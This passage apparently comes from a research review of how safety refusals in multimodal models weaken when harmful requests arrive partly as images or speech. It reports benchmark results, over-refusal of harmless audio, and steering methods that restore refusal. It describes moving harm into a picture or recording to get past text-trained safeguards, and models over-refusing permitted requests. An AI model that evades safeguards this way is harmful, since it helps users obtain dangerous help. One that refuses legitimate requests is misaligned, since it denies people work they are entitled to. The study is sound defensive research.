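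All the vectors have length one. Suppose they have two dimensions, and the pictures of a cat and a dog lie at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), while the words "cat" and "dog" lie at (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6). The pictures average (0.8, 0) and the words average (−0.8, 0), so the gap between them is 1.6. The cat picture has a cosine of −0.28 with "cat" and −1 with "dog", so a system that picks the caption with the highest cosine will choose correctly. But the cat picture has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog picture, so it lies closer to the dog picture than to the word "cat".

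Subtracting each modality's average puts the cat picture and the word "cat" at the same point. In this example, both views are correct, because the pictures lie in a region of their own and are arranged in the same way as the words.

*Understanding the Modality Gap* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gap to the cone effect, in which each modality's vectors occupy only a narrow part of the space.

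A similar separation exists at the input of multimodal language models. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that for most image patches, the visual token had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with even the closest word embedding. Kielian and colleagues' speech vectors were about as far from any word. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) reports that encoder outputs also have much larger norms (vector lengths) than word embeddings, and that a substantial difference remained after the projector in every model analysed.

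The separation varies in strength. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that visual tokens partly align with the embedding table. Krojer and colleagues' figures suggest that the degree of alignment depends on the language model. Comparing visual tokens with the table made 34 to 62 percent of them interpretable in models built on OLMo, but less than 20 percent in those built on Qwen2.

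The gap between image and text representations can also shrink inside the model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that the two occupy separate cones in the middle layers but merge by the last ones if the visual tokens are part of the input sequence. When the image was fed into the model's layers instead, they stayed separate throughout. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing* also finds that the language model does some of the conversion from images to words, since reading its last layer at a visual token's position often produces relevant words.

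### Whether vision and language models converge

Removing the average offset makes pictures match words only if the two are arranged the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that arrangements become more alike as models improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that what people perceive is a shadow of a single reality.

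Their test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model finds the 10 most similar pictures and a language model finds the 10 most similar captions. The score is the share of items on both lists:

agreement = (number of items on both lists) / k, with k = 10

If three of the ten pictures belong to captions on the other list, the agreement is 0.3. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far larger collections. For one pair of models, the average agreement was 0.135 with the original 1,024 pictures, where chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million pictures, the agreement fell to 0.008. Two vision models compared the same way still agreed.

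The small collection had hidden a difference between the models. When a collection holds only a few cars, both models pick those as the neighbours of a car. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks captions that mention the same make. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists of neighbours as the collection grew, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

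Koepke and colleagues found that agreement with vision models levels off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that it still rises with capability if the captions are clean and informative enough. But that paper too found much less agreement between vision and language models than between two models of the same kind.

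Training method may matter more than model size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on two modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, under certain conditions. Both modalities must depict the same world, and the pairs of examples used to train each model must be related in the same way. Next-word prediction meets these conditions poorly. A text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained by a method that comes closer to meeting them, reached an agreement of 0.184 with vision models. Qwen2.5-72B, which is 660 times as large, reached 0.154.

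### Concepts that do not carry over

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that part of the mismatch will persist at any scale because pictures and captions contain different information. Photographs of a street with red buses and an old building with a spire had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions had only 0.44. Two captions about small birds had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs had −0.06. Over a large set of captioned pictures, the typical difference in cosine similarity between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times the difference between two text models. The ratio was still 2.9 for CLIP's two encoders, which were trained together.

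Gideoni and colleagues then tested whether a projector can translate a concept missing from its training data. A matrix that maps English word vectors to Spanish ones can translate words it was not trained on, because the vectors are arranged similarly in both languages. The researchers removed several everyday concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from all the paired data used to train a version of LLaVA-1.5. Its image encoder had already learned to recognise these objects from labelled photographs, and its language model had been trained on text containing the words. Even so, the finished model named the missing object in only 21.5 percent of test pictures, compared with 87.3 percent after training on the full data. In a much smaller system, the figures were 1.2 and 84.0 percent.

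The model described a pizza as a "round pie with a crust" and took an umbrella for a kite. We would expect such mistakes if projection conveys an object's broad category but has to learn the exact one from examples. The mistakes also help reconcile this experiment with Merullo and colleagues' success, because their matrix learned from millions of captions that covered most common objects and so rarely had to translate a new one.

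The held-out concepts are worrying for safeguards because developers who filter harmful material out of their paired data may be holding out the content that the model should refuse. However, Gideoni and colleagues tested only harmless objects, and released models usually have encoders trained on captions. These encoders may already link many pictures of harmful content to words.

The researchers also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose encoders agreed more closely with the language model did better on tests that multimodal models often fail, such as counting the legs of an altered animal. Agreement was almost unrelated to scores on two tests of reasoning about pictures. These results are correlations, and the researchers have not yet shown that improving agreement would fix the failures.

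Knowledge can also fail to pass from pictures to text. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) asked models to count rectangles and trapeziums, presented either as a picture or as a shuffled list of coordinates for their edges. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did far better with the picture. Given only the coordinates, they did no better than the text-only models they were built from. Measurements of the hidden states also showed no more visual structure in the multimodal models than in the text-only ones.

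Singh and colleagues call this weak multimodality. The model can answer questions about a picture, but its visual training doesn't change how it processes text. They partly fixed this by training a copy of the model to produce, from the coordinates alone, the hidden states that the original produced from the picture. The copy then counted better, even with more shapes than it had trained on. The study used a single artificial task and tested transfer from images to text, whereas a safeguard learned on text would have to transfer to images. But it shows that what a model learns in one modality can fail to carry over to another, even when the same layers process both.

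### Matched spoken and written questions

Speech allows a cleaner comparison, because a recorded question and its transcript can contain the same words. Xiang and colleagues built eight speech models from four language models, using Whisper's encoder and a small projector. The speech models scored on average about 25 percentage points lower on spoken questions than the original language models did on written ones. About 9 of those points were lost because speech training made the models worse at handling text. The other 16 were the gap between the same model's scores on written and spoken questions.

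Whether speech and text grew more alike inside these models depends on the measure. In deeper layers, the average speech and text vectors pointed in more similar directions but were also farther apart. Both can happen if the vectors get longer. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles are about 1.4 apart, while two of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart.

Direction was more useful than distance. In models tuned with LoRA, the average cosine between speech and text accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the performance gap, compared with 39 percent in fully tuned models. Xiang and colleagues then rotated the three speech vectors that matched their text counterparts worst so that each pointed the same way as its counterpart. Accuracy rose in three of four models, in one case from 45.8 to 49.2 percent, but fell in the fourth from 36.5 to 32.9 percent. Giving speech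 vectors the same length as their text counterparts lowered accuracy in seven of eight trials.

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, found that similar vectors do not guarantee similar answers. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the vectors for spoken and written versions of a set of reasoning problems were arranged similarly, but the model answered 72.7 percent of the written problems correctly and 59.9 percent of the spoken ones. Most of the difference came from puzzles about who is telling the truth, on which it scored 89.6 percent in writing and 52.0 percent in speech.

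They separated later, as the answer formed. At each layer, the researchers measured how strongly the model favoured the correct answer:

margin = probability of the correct answer − highest probability of any other answer

On the 233 problems that the model solved only in writing, the margin in the last six layers was larger for text by 0.135 on average. On the 107 that it solved only in speech, the margin was larger for speech by 0.230. The model also spread its attention over a larger share of the tokens when the question was spoken. Speeding up the recordings by 20 percent corrected 61 of 178 errors that occurred only with speech.

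When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech vectors at the input to have the same average and spread as text, accuracy on the reasoning problems fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent. A similar adjustment made more visual tokens interpretable in LatentLens. Removing an offset can therefore make the vectors easier for a researcher to interpret but less useful to the model, perhaps because the model had learned to use them with the offset in place.

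MiniCPM-o showed a pattern similar to Qwen2.5-Omni's, but Qwen2-Audio showed only weak similarity between speech and text at any layer. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the recordings were synthetic.

Another way to define alignment ignores the vectors and compares only the model's predictions. At Apple, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, define misalignment as

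M = Σ KL( p(next word | text) ‖ p(next word | same content, partly as speech) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Across the models trained in the study, M accounted for 75 percent of the variation in performance on speech. Damage to the original text abilities explained only about 5 percent of the remaining variation.

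More training with the standard loss on ordinary speech collections, which cover few subjects, increased M. M fell when the speech model learned to reproduce the original language model's predictions from text. Cuervo and colleagues deliberately chose an encoder whose output is not text-like, so speech can lead to text-like behaviour without resembling text at the input.

Training can nearly close the performance gap, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, hidden states similar to those for text, and replies similar in meaning to those for text. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on spoken questions rose from 71.3 to 76.8 percent, or 98.9 percent of its original language model's score on written questions. Because the method combines three rewards,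 the gain doesn't show how much rewarding similar hidden states contributed.

### Speech made only of word embeddings

If the trouble were simply that speech lies outside the part of the input space that text uses, confining it there should make it work like text. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built a connector that does this. For each short stretch of sound, it picks 16 of the 152,064 rows in the embedding table of Qwen2.5-7B and averages them:

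h = Σ αᵥ eᵥ, with every αᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵥ = 1

Here eᵥ is the embedding of token v. Every audio token is therefore a blend of real word embeddings. The researchers trained the connector only on transcription, emotion recognition and spoken reasoning, and didn't specify which tokens it should pick.

The blends conveyed both words and tone. The model transcribed clean recordings with a word error rate of 3.98 percent and identified the speaker's emotion in 84.3 percent of test recordings. But the tokens selected by the connector did not spell out the transcript or name the emotion. A word for an emotion appeared in only 0.08 percent of selections, and the most frequent tokens were unrelated pieces of words. A simple classifier given only counts of the selected tokens still identified the emotion 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for one that used Whisper's averaged vectors.

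The connector had in effect learned a code with word embeddings as its symbols. When Hsu and colleagues shuffled which embedding belonged to which token inside the connector, the audio tokens were still blends of real embeddings, but the word error rate rose above 97 percent. SpeechMapper also keeps speech close to the embedding table, but unlike the connector, it learned to reproduce the embeddings of the transcript in order.

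The language model also had to learn the code. The researchers trained about 705 million of its attention weights, and its score on a test of following written instructions fell from 71.4 to 59.3 percent. They used one encoder, one language model and one training run per setup, and did not train a matching version without the constraint, so the experiment can't show whether the constraint helped or hurt. It does show that a vector can lie among word embeddings without sharing the meaning of any nearby word.

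### What "close to text" can mean

Many of the apparent disagreements come from using one phrase for several properties.

| Meaning of "close to text" | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| Near a word's embedding | Rarely true. The closest word usually has a cosine of about 0.1 |
| Made from word embeddings | True of Hsu and colleagues' connector by design, but the chosen tokens don't spell out the content |
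| Nearest to relevant words in context | True of 68 percent of visual tokens in LatentLens |
| Arranged like words | True of broad categories, much less of fine detail |
| Leads to the same answers | Often false for speech, though training can bring the scores close |

LatentLens's 68 percent is compatible with the cosines of about 0.1 because LatentLens makes its comparison with words in context, while the cosines are measured against isolated entries in a table. Merullo and colleagues showed that a matrix can convey enough information for a good caption, which doesn't require the exact match that Gideoni and colleagues ruled out. The modality gap is an offset between the modalities' averages, so the modalities can still share an arrangement.

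Two disagreements remain once the terms are clear. The first is whether better models will share fine detail as well as broad categories. Gideoni and colleagues think the data prevent a full match, while the results with small text encoders suggest that a different training method could still produce a much closer one. The second is how much a model can do with a concept that never appeared in its paired data. The figure was 21.5 percent for everyday objects in one model, and none of these experiments measured it for harmful requests.

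## How far refusal learned on text weakens for images and speech

A paired test measures how well refusal carries over from text to images. Researchers give a model each harmful request twice, once entirely as text and once with part of it in an image, and compare the refusal rates. If the safeguard covered both forms equally, the rates would be the same.

### The same request in text and with an image

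Zhang and colleagues ran this test on 972 harmful requests, covering eight categories of harm, from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection that has each request both as text alone and as text with an image.

| Model | Refused as text (%) | Refused with image (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
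| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2 | 49.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 |

The refusal rate fell by an average of 31.6 percentage points in the four open models (the first four in the table). LLaVA-1.5 refused 404 of the written requests but only six of the versions with images. Its safeguard was weak even for text, but Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision refused about four-fifths of the written requests and only half of the versions with images. The refusal rate fell somewhat less in the two commercial models.

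Llama 3.2 Vision takes in images through cross-attention, but its refusal rate fell about as much as LLaVA-NeXT's. This suggests that the problem isn't specific to models that place visual tokens among the words.

A lower refusal rate would mean little if the image version had changed the request or made it too vague to understand. Zhang and colleagues checked for both problems, first by asking two models whether the two versions of each request had the same intent. GPT-5.4-mini judged that they did for 97 percent of the harmful requests, and Gemini-3-Flash for 98 percent.

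They then looked at what the four open models wrote when they did not refuse a request with an image. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the responses by how fully they addressed the harmful intent. On average, 61 percent addressed it fully, 31 percent partly, and 7 percent were off topic. The models had usually understood enough of the request to respond to it.

These checks make misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for most of the fall, but they don't rule out the effect of bluntness. A model may be more likely to refuse the blunter of two versions with the same intent. A response can also address a harmful request without giving harmful help. Only 25 percent of LLaVA-NeXT's responses fully addressed the intent, compared with 80 percent of Llama 3.2 Vision's. The test therefore measures the fall in refusals, but not how much more harm the models' answers could do.

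### Openly harmful text with different images

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment that gives a very different impression. It tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The test set, VISAFE-EVAL, combines each of 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions and three types of question, for about 11,300 combinations per model.

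The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture related to the harmful request, and an image of the request as printed text, as handwriting or as a poster. The question was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral question about the activity in the picture. GPT-4o classified each response as a refusal or not.

When the question was openly harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90 percent of the time in every image condition. The average refusal rate across all ten was 92.6 percent without an image, 90.9 percent with a harmful image, and 95.0 percent with an ordinary photograph.

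| Image | Harmful question | Neutral question | Unrelated harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.6 | – | 2.6 |
| blank | 92.5 | – | 4.6 |
| ordinary photograph | 95.0 | – | 13.9 |
| harmful picture | 90.9 | 65.3 | 18.0 |
| the request in print | 89.4 | 87.5 | 29.2 |

*Average refusal rate of the ten models, in percent, calculated from Li and colleagues' results.*

The averages hide differences between models. A harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate from 90.7 to 76.9 percent and that of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 79.2 to 67.8 percent. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL switched from refusing to answering, it mentioned the image before it complied. Qwen3-VL-2B, however, refused harmful questions more often with an image (between 88 and 99 percent) than without one (85.6 percent), even if the image was blank.

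### Why the two tests differ

The tests put the harm in different places. In MM-SafetyBench's image versions, the picture supplies part of the request, so the model has to combine it with the text to find the full meaning. In the harmful-question column of VISAFE-EVAL, the text contains the whole request, so a model can refuse correctly without using the picture. This column tests whether adding an image disrupts a refusal that the text alone would trigger, and in most of the models the image rarely did.

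The neutral questions come closer to Zhang and colleagues' test, because any sign of harm has to come from the picture. With a harmful picture, the average refusal rate was 65.3 percent, about 27 percentage points lower than for the same requests in writing. Rates also varied much more between models, from 10.4 percent for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. But the picture and written versions are not true pairs, because a neutral question about a disturbing picture may have a harmless answer. Some of the missing refusals may therefore not be failures.

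The researchers also selected their requests differently. Li and colleagues collected 1,873 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench and HarmBench, another public collection, and kept 992 after a quality check. They then kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so the test was bound to show high refusal rates for text. Zhang and colleagues used no such filter, and their models refused between 30 and 83 percent of the written requests.

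The filter removed more than half of the 992 requests, including many of the borderline ones. Those that remained, which nearly every model refuses in text, are probably blatantly harmful. This matters because an image could make a blatant request seem somewhat less harmful and models would still refuse it, while the same shift might lead them to answer a borderline request. Li and colleagues say that their conclusions apply only to requests that models reliably refuse in text.

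Both experiments included Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A picture lowered its refusal rate by 32.2 points in Zhang and colleagues' test and by 13.8 points in the harmful-question part of VISAFE-EVAL. The choice of models can't explain this gap. Subject matter is unlikely to explain much of it, because most of the requests in VISAFE-EVAL (370 of 472) also came from MM-SafetyBench.

Where the harm appears affects the refusal rate even with the selection held fixed. Within VISAFE-EVAL, Qwen2.5-VL refused 76.9 percent of requests that paired the harmful picture with the harmful question, and 62.1 percent of those that paired it with the neutral question. The effect of selection is harder to measure, because the grid contains only requests that passed the filter.

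Together, the experiments indicate that models usually still refuse a blatantly harmful written request when an image accompanies it. Refusal weakens much more when the model needs the image to recognise the harm.

### Text that gives the picture away

This distinction also affects how to interpret other image safety tests. Suppose someone sends a photograph of chocolate and asks whether a dog can eat it. A model can warn them without using the photograph if the question includes the word "chocolate", but it has to recognise what the photograph shows if the question uses only "this".

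The first case is an example of visual leakage, in which the text reveals the danger in the image. A model can then score well on an image safety test from the question alone. VLSBench, a collection of images and questions, was designed to avoid this by keeping the danger out of the text. The harmful questions in VISAFE-EVAL are an extreme case of visual leakage because they state the whole request.

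When the question was neutral, pictures containing harmful writing led to refusals 87.5 percent of the time in VISAFE-EVAL, compared with 65.3 percent for pictures of harmful scenes. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 89.2 and 57.8 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends more on harmful text that the model can read in the picture than on harmful scenes, which led them to look for separate safety neurons for text and images.

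When the question was harmless, some models refused about as often with an ordinary photograph as with a harmful picture. Qwen2.5-VL refused 3.5 percent of these questions without an image, 18.4 percent with an ordinary photograph and 18.6 percent with a harmful picture. InternVL3.5-8B refused slightly more often with ordinary photographs than with harmful pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B refused much more often when the picture was harmful, at 24.8 percent compared with 8.8 percent for ordinary photographs.

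All these refusals count as over-refusal, because the question was harmless and unrelated to the picture. A model that refuses more often whenever it receives an image might look safer on a test with only harmful requests. The results with ordinary photographs show how much of the increase is unrelated to detecting harm.

### Spoken requests

A spoken request can match its written version word for word. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted openly harmful requests in English and Chinese into synthetic speech. They discarded recordings that a speech recogniser transcribed with a word error rate above 5 percent, so that unclear speech would not distort the results.

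| Model | English text | English speech | Chinese text | Chinese speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 93.5 |

*Share of openly harmful requests that each model refused or redirected to safe help, in percent.*

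The three open models, at the top of the table, refused almost equally often in text and speech. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often in speech, by 9.6 points in English. Gemini-3-Flash refused more often in English speech but slightly less often in Chinese speech. With more varied voices and background sounds, its refusal rate for Chinese speech dropped further, to 84.7 percent. Wang and colleagues found that inputs crafted to defeat refusal worked in both text and speech.

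Other experiments found that speech does weaken safeguards. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, gave two open models 1,400 synthetic spoken requests in 14 categories of harm. They scored only responses that showed the model had understood the request. Safety scores were about 31 percent lower for speech than for text with Qwen2-Audio and 22 percent lower with Phi-4-Multimodal. A relative loss of 31 percent would turn a score of 90 into about 62.

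The two models refused only about half of the spoken requests, but a response can be harmless without being a refusal. Phi-4-Multimodal refused 50 percent of requests on average, gave harmless responses to 40 percent, and gave risky or harmful ones to 10 percent. It refused 85 percent of requests about violating privacy but only 10 percent of those about controversial topics. When it didn't refuse a request about a controversial topic, it nearly always gave a harmless answer, so the refusal rate alone would greatly overstate the danger.

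*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used human voices instead of synthetic ones. Volunteers recorded harmful statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and wrote a short follow-up question for each. The study compared these requests with fully written ones, presented either alone or with silence or background noise. It tested eight models and counted responses that were unsafe or controversial (harmful depending on the context). About a third of the requests concerned stereotypes, which models often discuss without refusing.

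Across all eight models, the odds of an unsafe or controversial response were about 2.6 times as high when the harmful part was spoken as when the whole request was written. Adding silence or noise to a written request also raised the odds, but by less. In Voxtral, an open model, this irrelevant audio increased the share of such responses by up to 20 percentage points. In the open models, the rate was generally lowest for text alone, higher for text with irrelevant audio, and highest for speech, although Qwen3-Omni followed this pattern only weakly. The two Gemini models showed no sign of being especially sensitive to audio.

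The model mattered much more than the form of the request. Voxtral's odds of giving an unsafe or controversial response were about 30 times those of GPT-realtime-2, OpenAI's speech model. GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe responses 1.1 percent of the time, but another 9.9 percent of its responses were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Savoldi and colleagues count these separately because a model that understood the request better might have answered it.

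Differences between models explain part of the disagreement among these experiments. Qwen3-Omni's safeguards held up fairly well in speech in both tests that included it, while those of the older Qwen2-Audio weakened considerably. The form of the requests may also matter. Wang and colleagues put the whole request into speech, whereas Savoldi and colleagues split it between a spoken statement and a written question. Zhang and colleagues split their image requests in a similar way. Splitting a request may weaken refusal by itself, but none of these experiments directly compared split and unsplit speech.

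Whether speech weakens a model's refusals can depend on the type of harm. Wang and colleagues also asked models to repeat, format or save confidential details such as passwords and account numbers. Gemini-3-Pro revealed them in 24 percent of written requests and 78 percent of spoken ones, although it was better at refusing openly harmful requests when they were spoken. The open models revealed them slightly less often in speech than in text. Gemini-3-Flash revealed the details in 89 percent of spoken English examples, even though it identified 98 percent of those examples as sensitive when asked.

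*Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise found that a model's average can hide large differences between types of harm. For spoken requests, Gemini-3-Flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28.2 points below its overall rate when the harm was physical and 17.2 points above it when the harm was psychological.

### Danger that only the sound reveals

In all these comparisons, the harm is in the words themselves. Wang and colleagues also tested requests that are harmless as text but risky because of who is speaking or what is happening nearby. A model should respond differently to a child who asks how to use a power drill than to an adult. Before each test, the researchers reminded the model that the right response might depend on the voice or background sounds, without saying which sound mattered.

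The researchers counted a response as aware of the risk only if it mentioned the relevant sound and then gave a warning, declined or redirected the speaker. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if it came from an adult. Gemini-3-Flash did best, but showed awareness in only 49.3 percent of cases. When the researchers instead gave three text models the transcript with the note "The speaker is a child", the safest model responded appropriately in 92.5 percent of cases.

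Some models did better with slurred speech. When a speaker who sounded impaired made a request that would be unsafe in that condition, such as asking for directions to drive home, Gemini-3-Pro showed awareness in 76.1 percent of cases and GPT-4o-Audio in 2.7 percent. When the speaker's condition was described in writing instead, the best text model scored 100 percent.

The problem arises partly because models fail to detect the sound, but detecting it doesn't always help. When asked directly, GPT-4o-Audio detected people talking in the background 57.5 percent of the time. But when a user asked for advice on a private matter with other people in earshot, it warned the user or held back in only 8.3 percent of cases. Gemini-3-Pro detected the voices 91.5 percent of the time and responded appropriately in 94.3 percent of cases, so models can learn to act on such cues.

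Synthetic speech probably does not explain these failures. When three adults recorded the same scripts for a subset of the tests, average scores changed by no more than 3.2 points. However, the scoring was strict, because a cautious answer earned no credit if it did not mention the child or the slurred speech.

### Harmless speech that models refuse

Background sound can also make a request safer than its words suggest. A question about killing an enemy, for example, is harmless if the speaker is playing a video game. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measures over-refusal in such cases by combining harmful-sounding speech with background audio from scenes such as sports, cooking and emergencies. People who checked a sample of the requests judged 92.0 percent harmful without the background and 95.3 percent harmless with it.

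The 12 models tested refused between 17.8 percent (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2 percent (Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite) of these harmless requests. A model could get a low rate by refusing hardly anything, so Yang and colleagues also measured how often each model refused the same speech without its harmless background. On a score out of 100 that combines the two measures, Qwen2-Audio reached 82.8 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 48.0, so Qwen2-Audio's low refusal rate did not come simply from answering everything.

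Adding a written description of the background lowered the average over-refusal rate in every model. Asking the model to reason about the whole scene before responding also lowered the rate, from 43.0 to 18.0 percent for GPT-Audio and from 31.2 to 5.2 percent for Gemini-3-Flash. The models could often decide correctly when the context was written out or when a prompt told them to consider it, but they did not do so reliably from the sound alone.

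Stricter instructions made over-refusal worse. A system prompt that emphasised safety produced the highest refusal rates, reaching 100 percent in some cases. A developer who responds to weak audio safeguards by making the model more cautious in general may therefore also block many legitimate requests.

### What developers report

Outside researchers produced all the results above, and developers of speech models publish comparatively little about safety. Savoldi and colleagues examined the model cards, technical reports and papers for 38 models that can follow spoken instructions, including four proprietary ones. They found a documented safety evaluation that listed the languages covered for only 11 models. The documentation for three others discussed safety without naming the languages.

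Nearly all the documented evaluations were in English only, and just three of the 38 models had results in any other language. But in *RedVox*, 10.0 percent of responses were unsafe in the other four languages, compared with 5.1 percent in English. Phi-4-Multimodal had the broadest published evaluation, with spoken inputs in eight languages, but its developers did not release the test data. In *RedVox*, up to 44 percent of Phi-4-Multimodal's responses were unsafe or controversial.

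## First explanation: the refusal mechanism survives but the input misses it

One explanation for the weaker refusals is that the refusal mechanism learned from text still works, but a request with an image or a recording fails to trigger it. The evidence for this has grown since 2024. Researchers first observed that images change a model's hidden states, then began altering those states directly to see whether the model would refuse.

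### The average shift that an image causes

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) suspected that the modality gap weakens refusals, because a refusal learned in the region where the model represents text may not work outside it. They paired each of 1,110 openly harmful written questions with a harmless photograph that wasn't needed to answer the question. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe responses 61.5 percent of the time with the photograph, 56.9 percent with a blank image and 1.9 percent with no image. When a written caption replaced the photograph, the rate was 5.5 percent.

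A blank image has no content to misread, so its mere presence must have weakened the refusals. The hidden states at the last token also formed separate clusters for inputs with and without an image. The researchers' method, CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), subtracts this shift:

corrected state = h(question, image) − α [h(question, meaningless image) − h(question)]

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, the bracketed term is the change that a meaningless image causes, and α sets how much of that change to remove. With α at 1 and the correction applied in every layer, LLaVA's rate of unsafe responses fell from 61.5 to 3.2 percent, while its score on a set of science questions fell from 68.0 to 66.1 percent. Using one average direction for all questions, instead of a separate correction for each, worked nearly as well, with an unsafe response rate of 5.4 percent, so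 the shift must be similar across questions. With α at 2, the correction was too strong and the model began to malfunction.

All the models in this study combined CLIP with Vicuna, and the effect of blank images has not replicated well since. In VISAFE-EVAL, a blank image barely changed the average refusal rate of ten models, most of them newer. CMRM also doesn't identify which part of the change caused by a meaningless image affects refusal, because it removes the whole change.

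### The part of the shift that affects refusal

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, isolated one part. They compared each image request with a written version in which a caption replaced the picture, and computed two vectors:

s = (mean hidden state of harmless text) − (mean hidden state of harmful text)

v = (mean hidden state with pictures) − (mean hidden state with captions)

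The vector s points from harmful to harmless, roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and v is the shift that comes from using a picture. The cosine between v and s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. A simple classifier, trained on the hidden states of text, labelled about 70 percent of the harmful image requests as safe. The researchers call this safety perception distortion.

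Their method, ShiftDC, computes v for each request separately and removes only the part that lies along s:

corrected state = h(question, picture) − [(v·s) / ‖s‖²] s

Before the correction, LLaVA-1.5 7B failed to refuse 70.5 percent of MM-SafetyBench requests that combined a picture with printed words. The correction lowered this to 43.6 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for the text versions. The model's score on a general test of image understanding barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

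Under the formula, the corrected hidden state has exactly the same position along s as the hidden state for the caption, so ShiftDC in effect replaces the picture's harm score with the caption's. The model refuses more often with the caption's score, but that doesn't show that the picture version contained the same information.

Two other results from Zou and colleagues fit poorly with a simple shift. A classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless image requests was right only about 65 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for text. If every image moved the hidden state by the same amount, the two groups of requests would stay as far apart as before, and the classifier would separate them easily. Pictures of scenes changed the rate of failed refusals by less than 5 points in all five models tested, while pictures of printed words raised it by 19 to 25 points. A shift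 caused by images in general would have appeared with both kinds of picture.

### The signed distance to the refusal boundary

Zhang and colleagues measured how far each request lies from the refusal boundary, the point at which a model refuses. They used their text-derived refusal direction at the layer where refused and harmless text differed most, which was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL. For each of 20 harmless inputs, they searched for the smallest push along this direction that made the model refuse. They set the boundary at the median of the 20 pushes.

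The signed distance of a request from the boundary is

δ = d · (e − m) − τ

- e is the hidden state at the request's last token, in the chosen layer.
- m is the average hidden state of harmless requests of the same kind, either text alone or text with an image.
- d is the refusal direction.
- τ is the refusal boundary for that kind of request.

The product d · (e − m) is the distance along the refusal direction between this request and a typical harmless one. If δ is positive, the request lies inside the boundary and the model usually refuses, while if δ is negative, it usually answers.

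Suppose again that hidden states have two dimensions and that d is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful text request has e = (5, 4), harmless text requests average m = (2, 0), and τ is 3. Then e − m is (3, 4), its dot product with d is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and δ is 5 − 3 = 2, so the model refuses. When part of the request is in an image, e is (8, 2), harmless image requests average m = (6, 1), and τ is 3.5. Then e − m is (2, 1), its dot product with d is 2, and δ is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, so the model answers. Moving e by 1.5 along d, to (8.9, 3.2), would bring it to the boundary, where δ is 0.

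Both calculations use the same direction d, which comes from text alone, but m and τ differ because Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary separately for text and for images. They describe the failure as harmful image requests landing on the wrong side of a boundary that still works. Strictly, only the direction carries over from text. If the boundary for images is farther out, the model would refuse a request that falls between the two boundaries when it comes as text but answer it when it comes with an image, even if the request's position relative to harmless requests had not changed.

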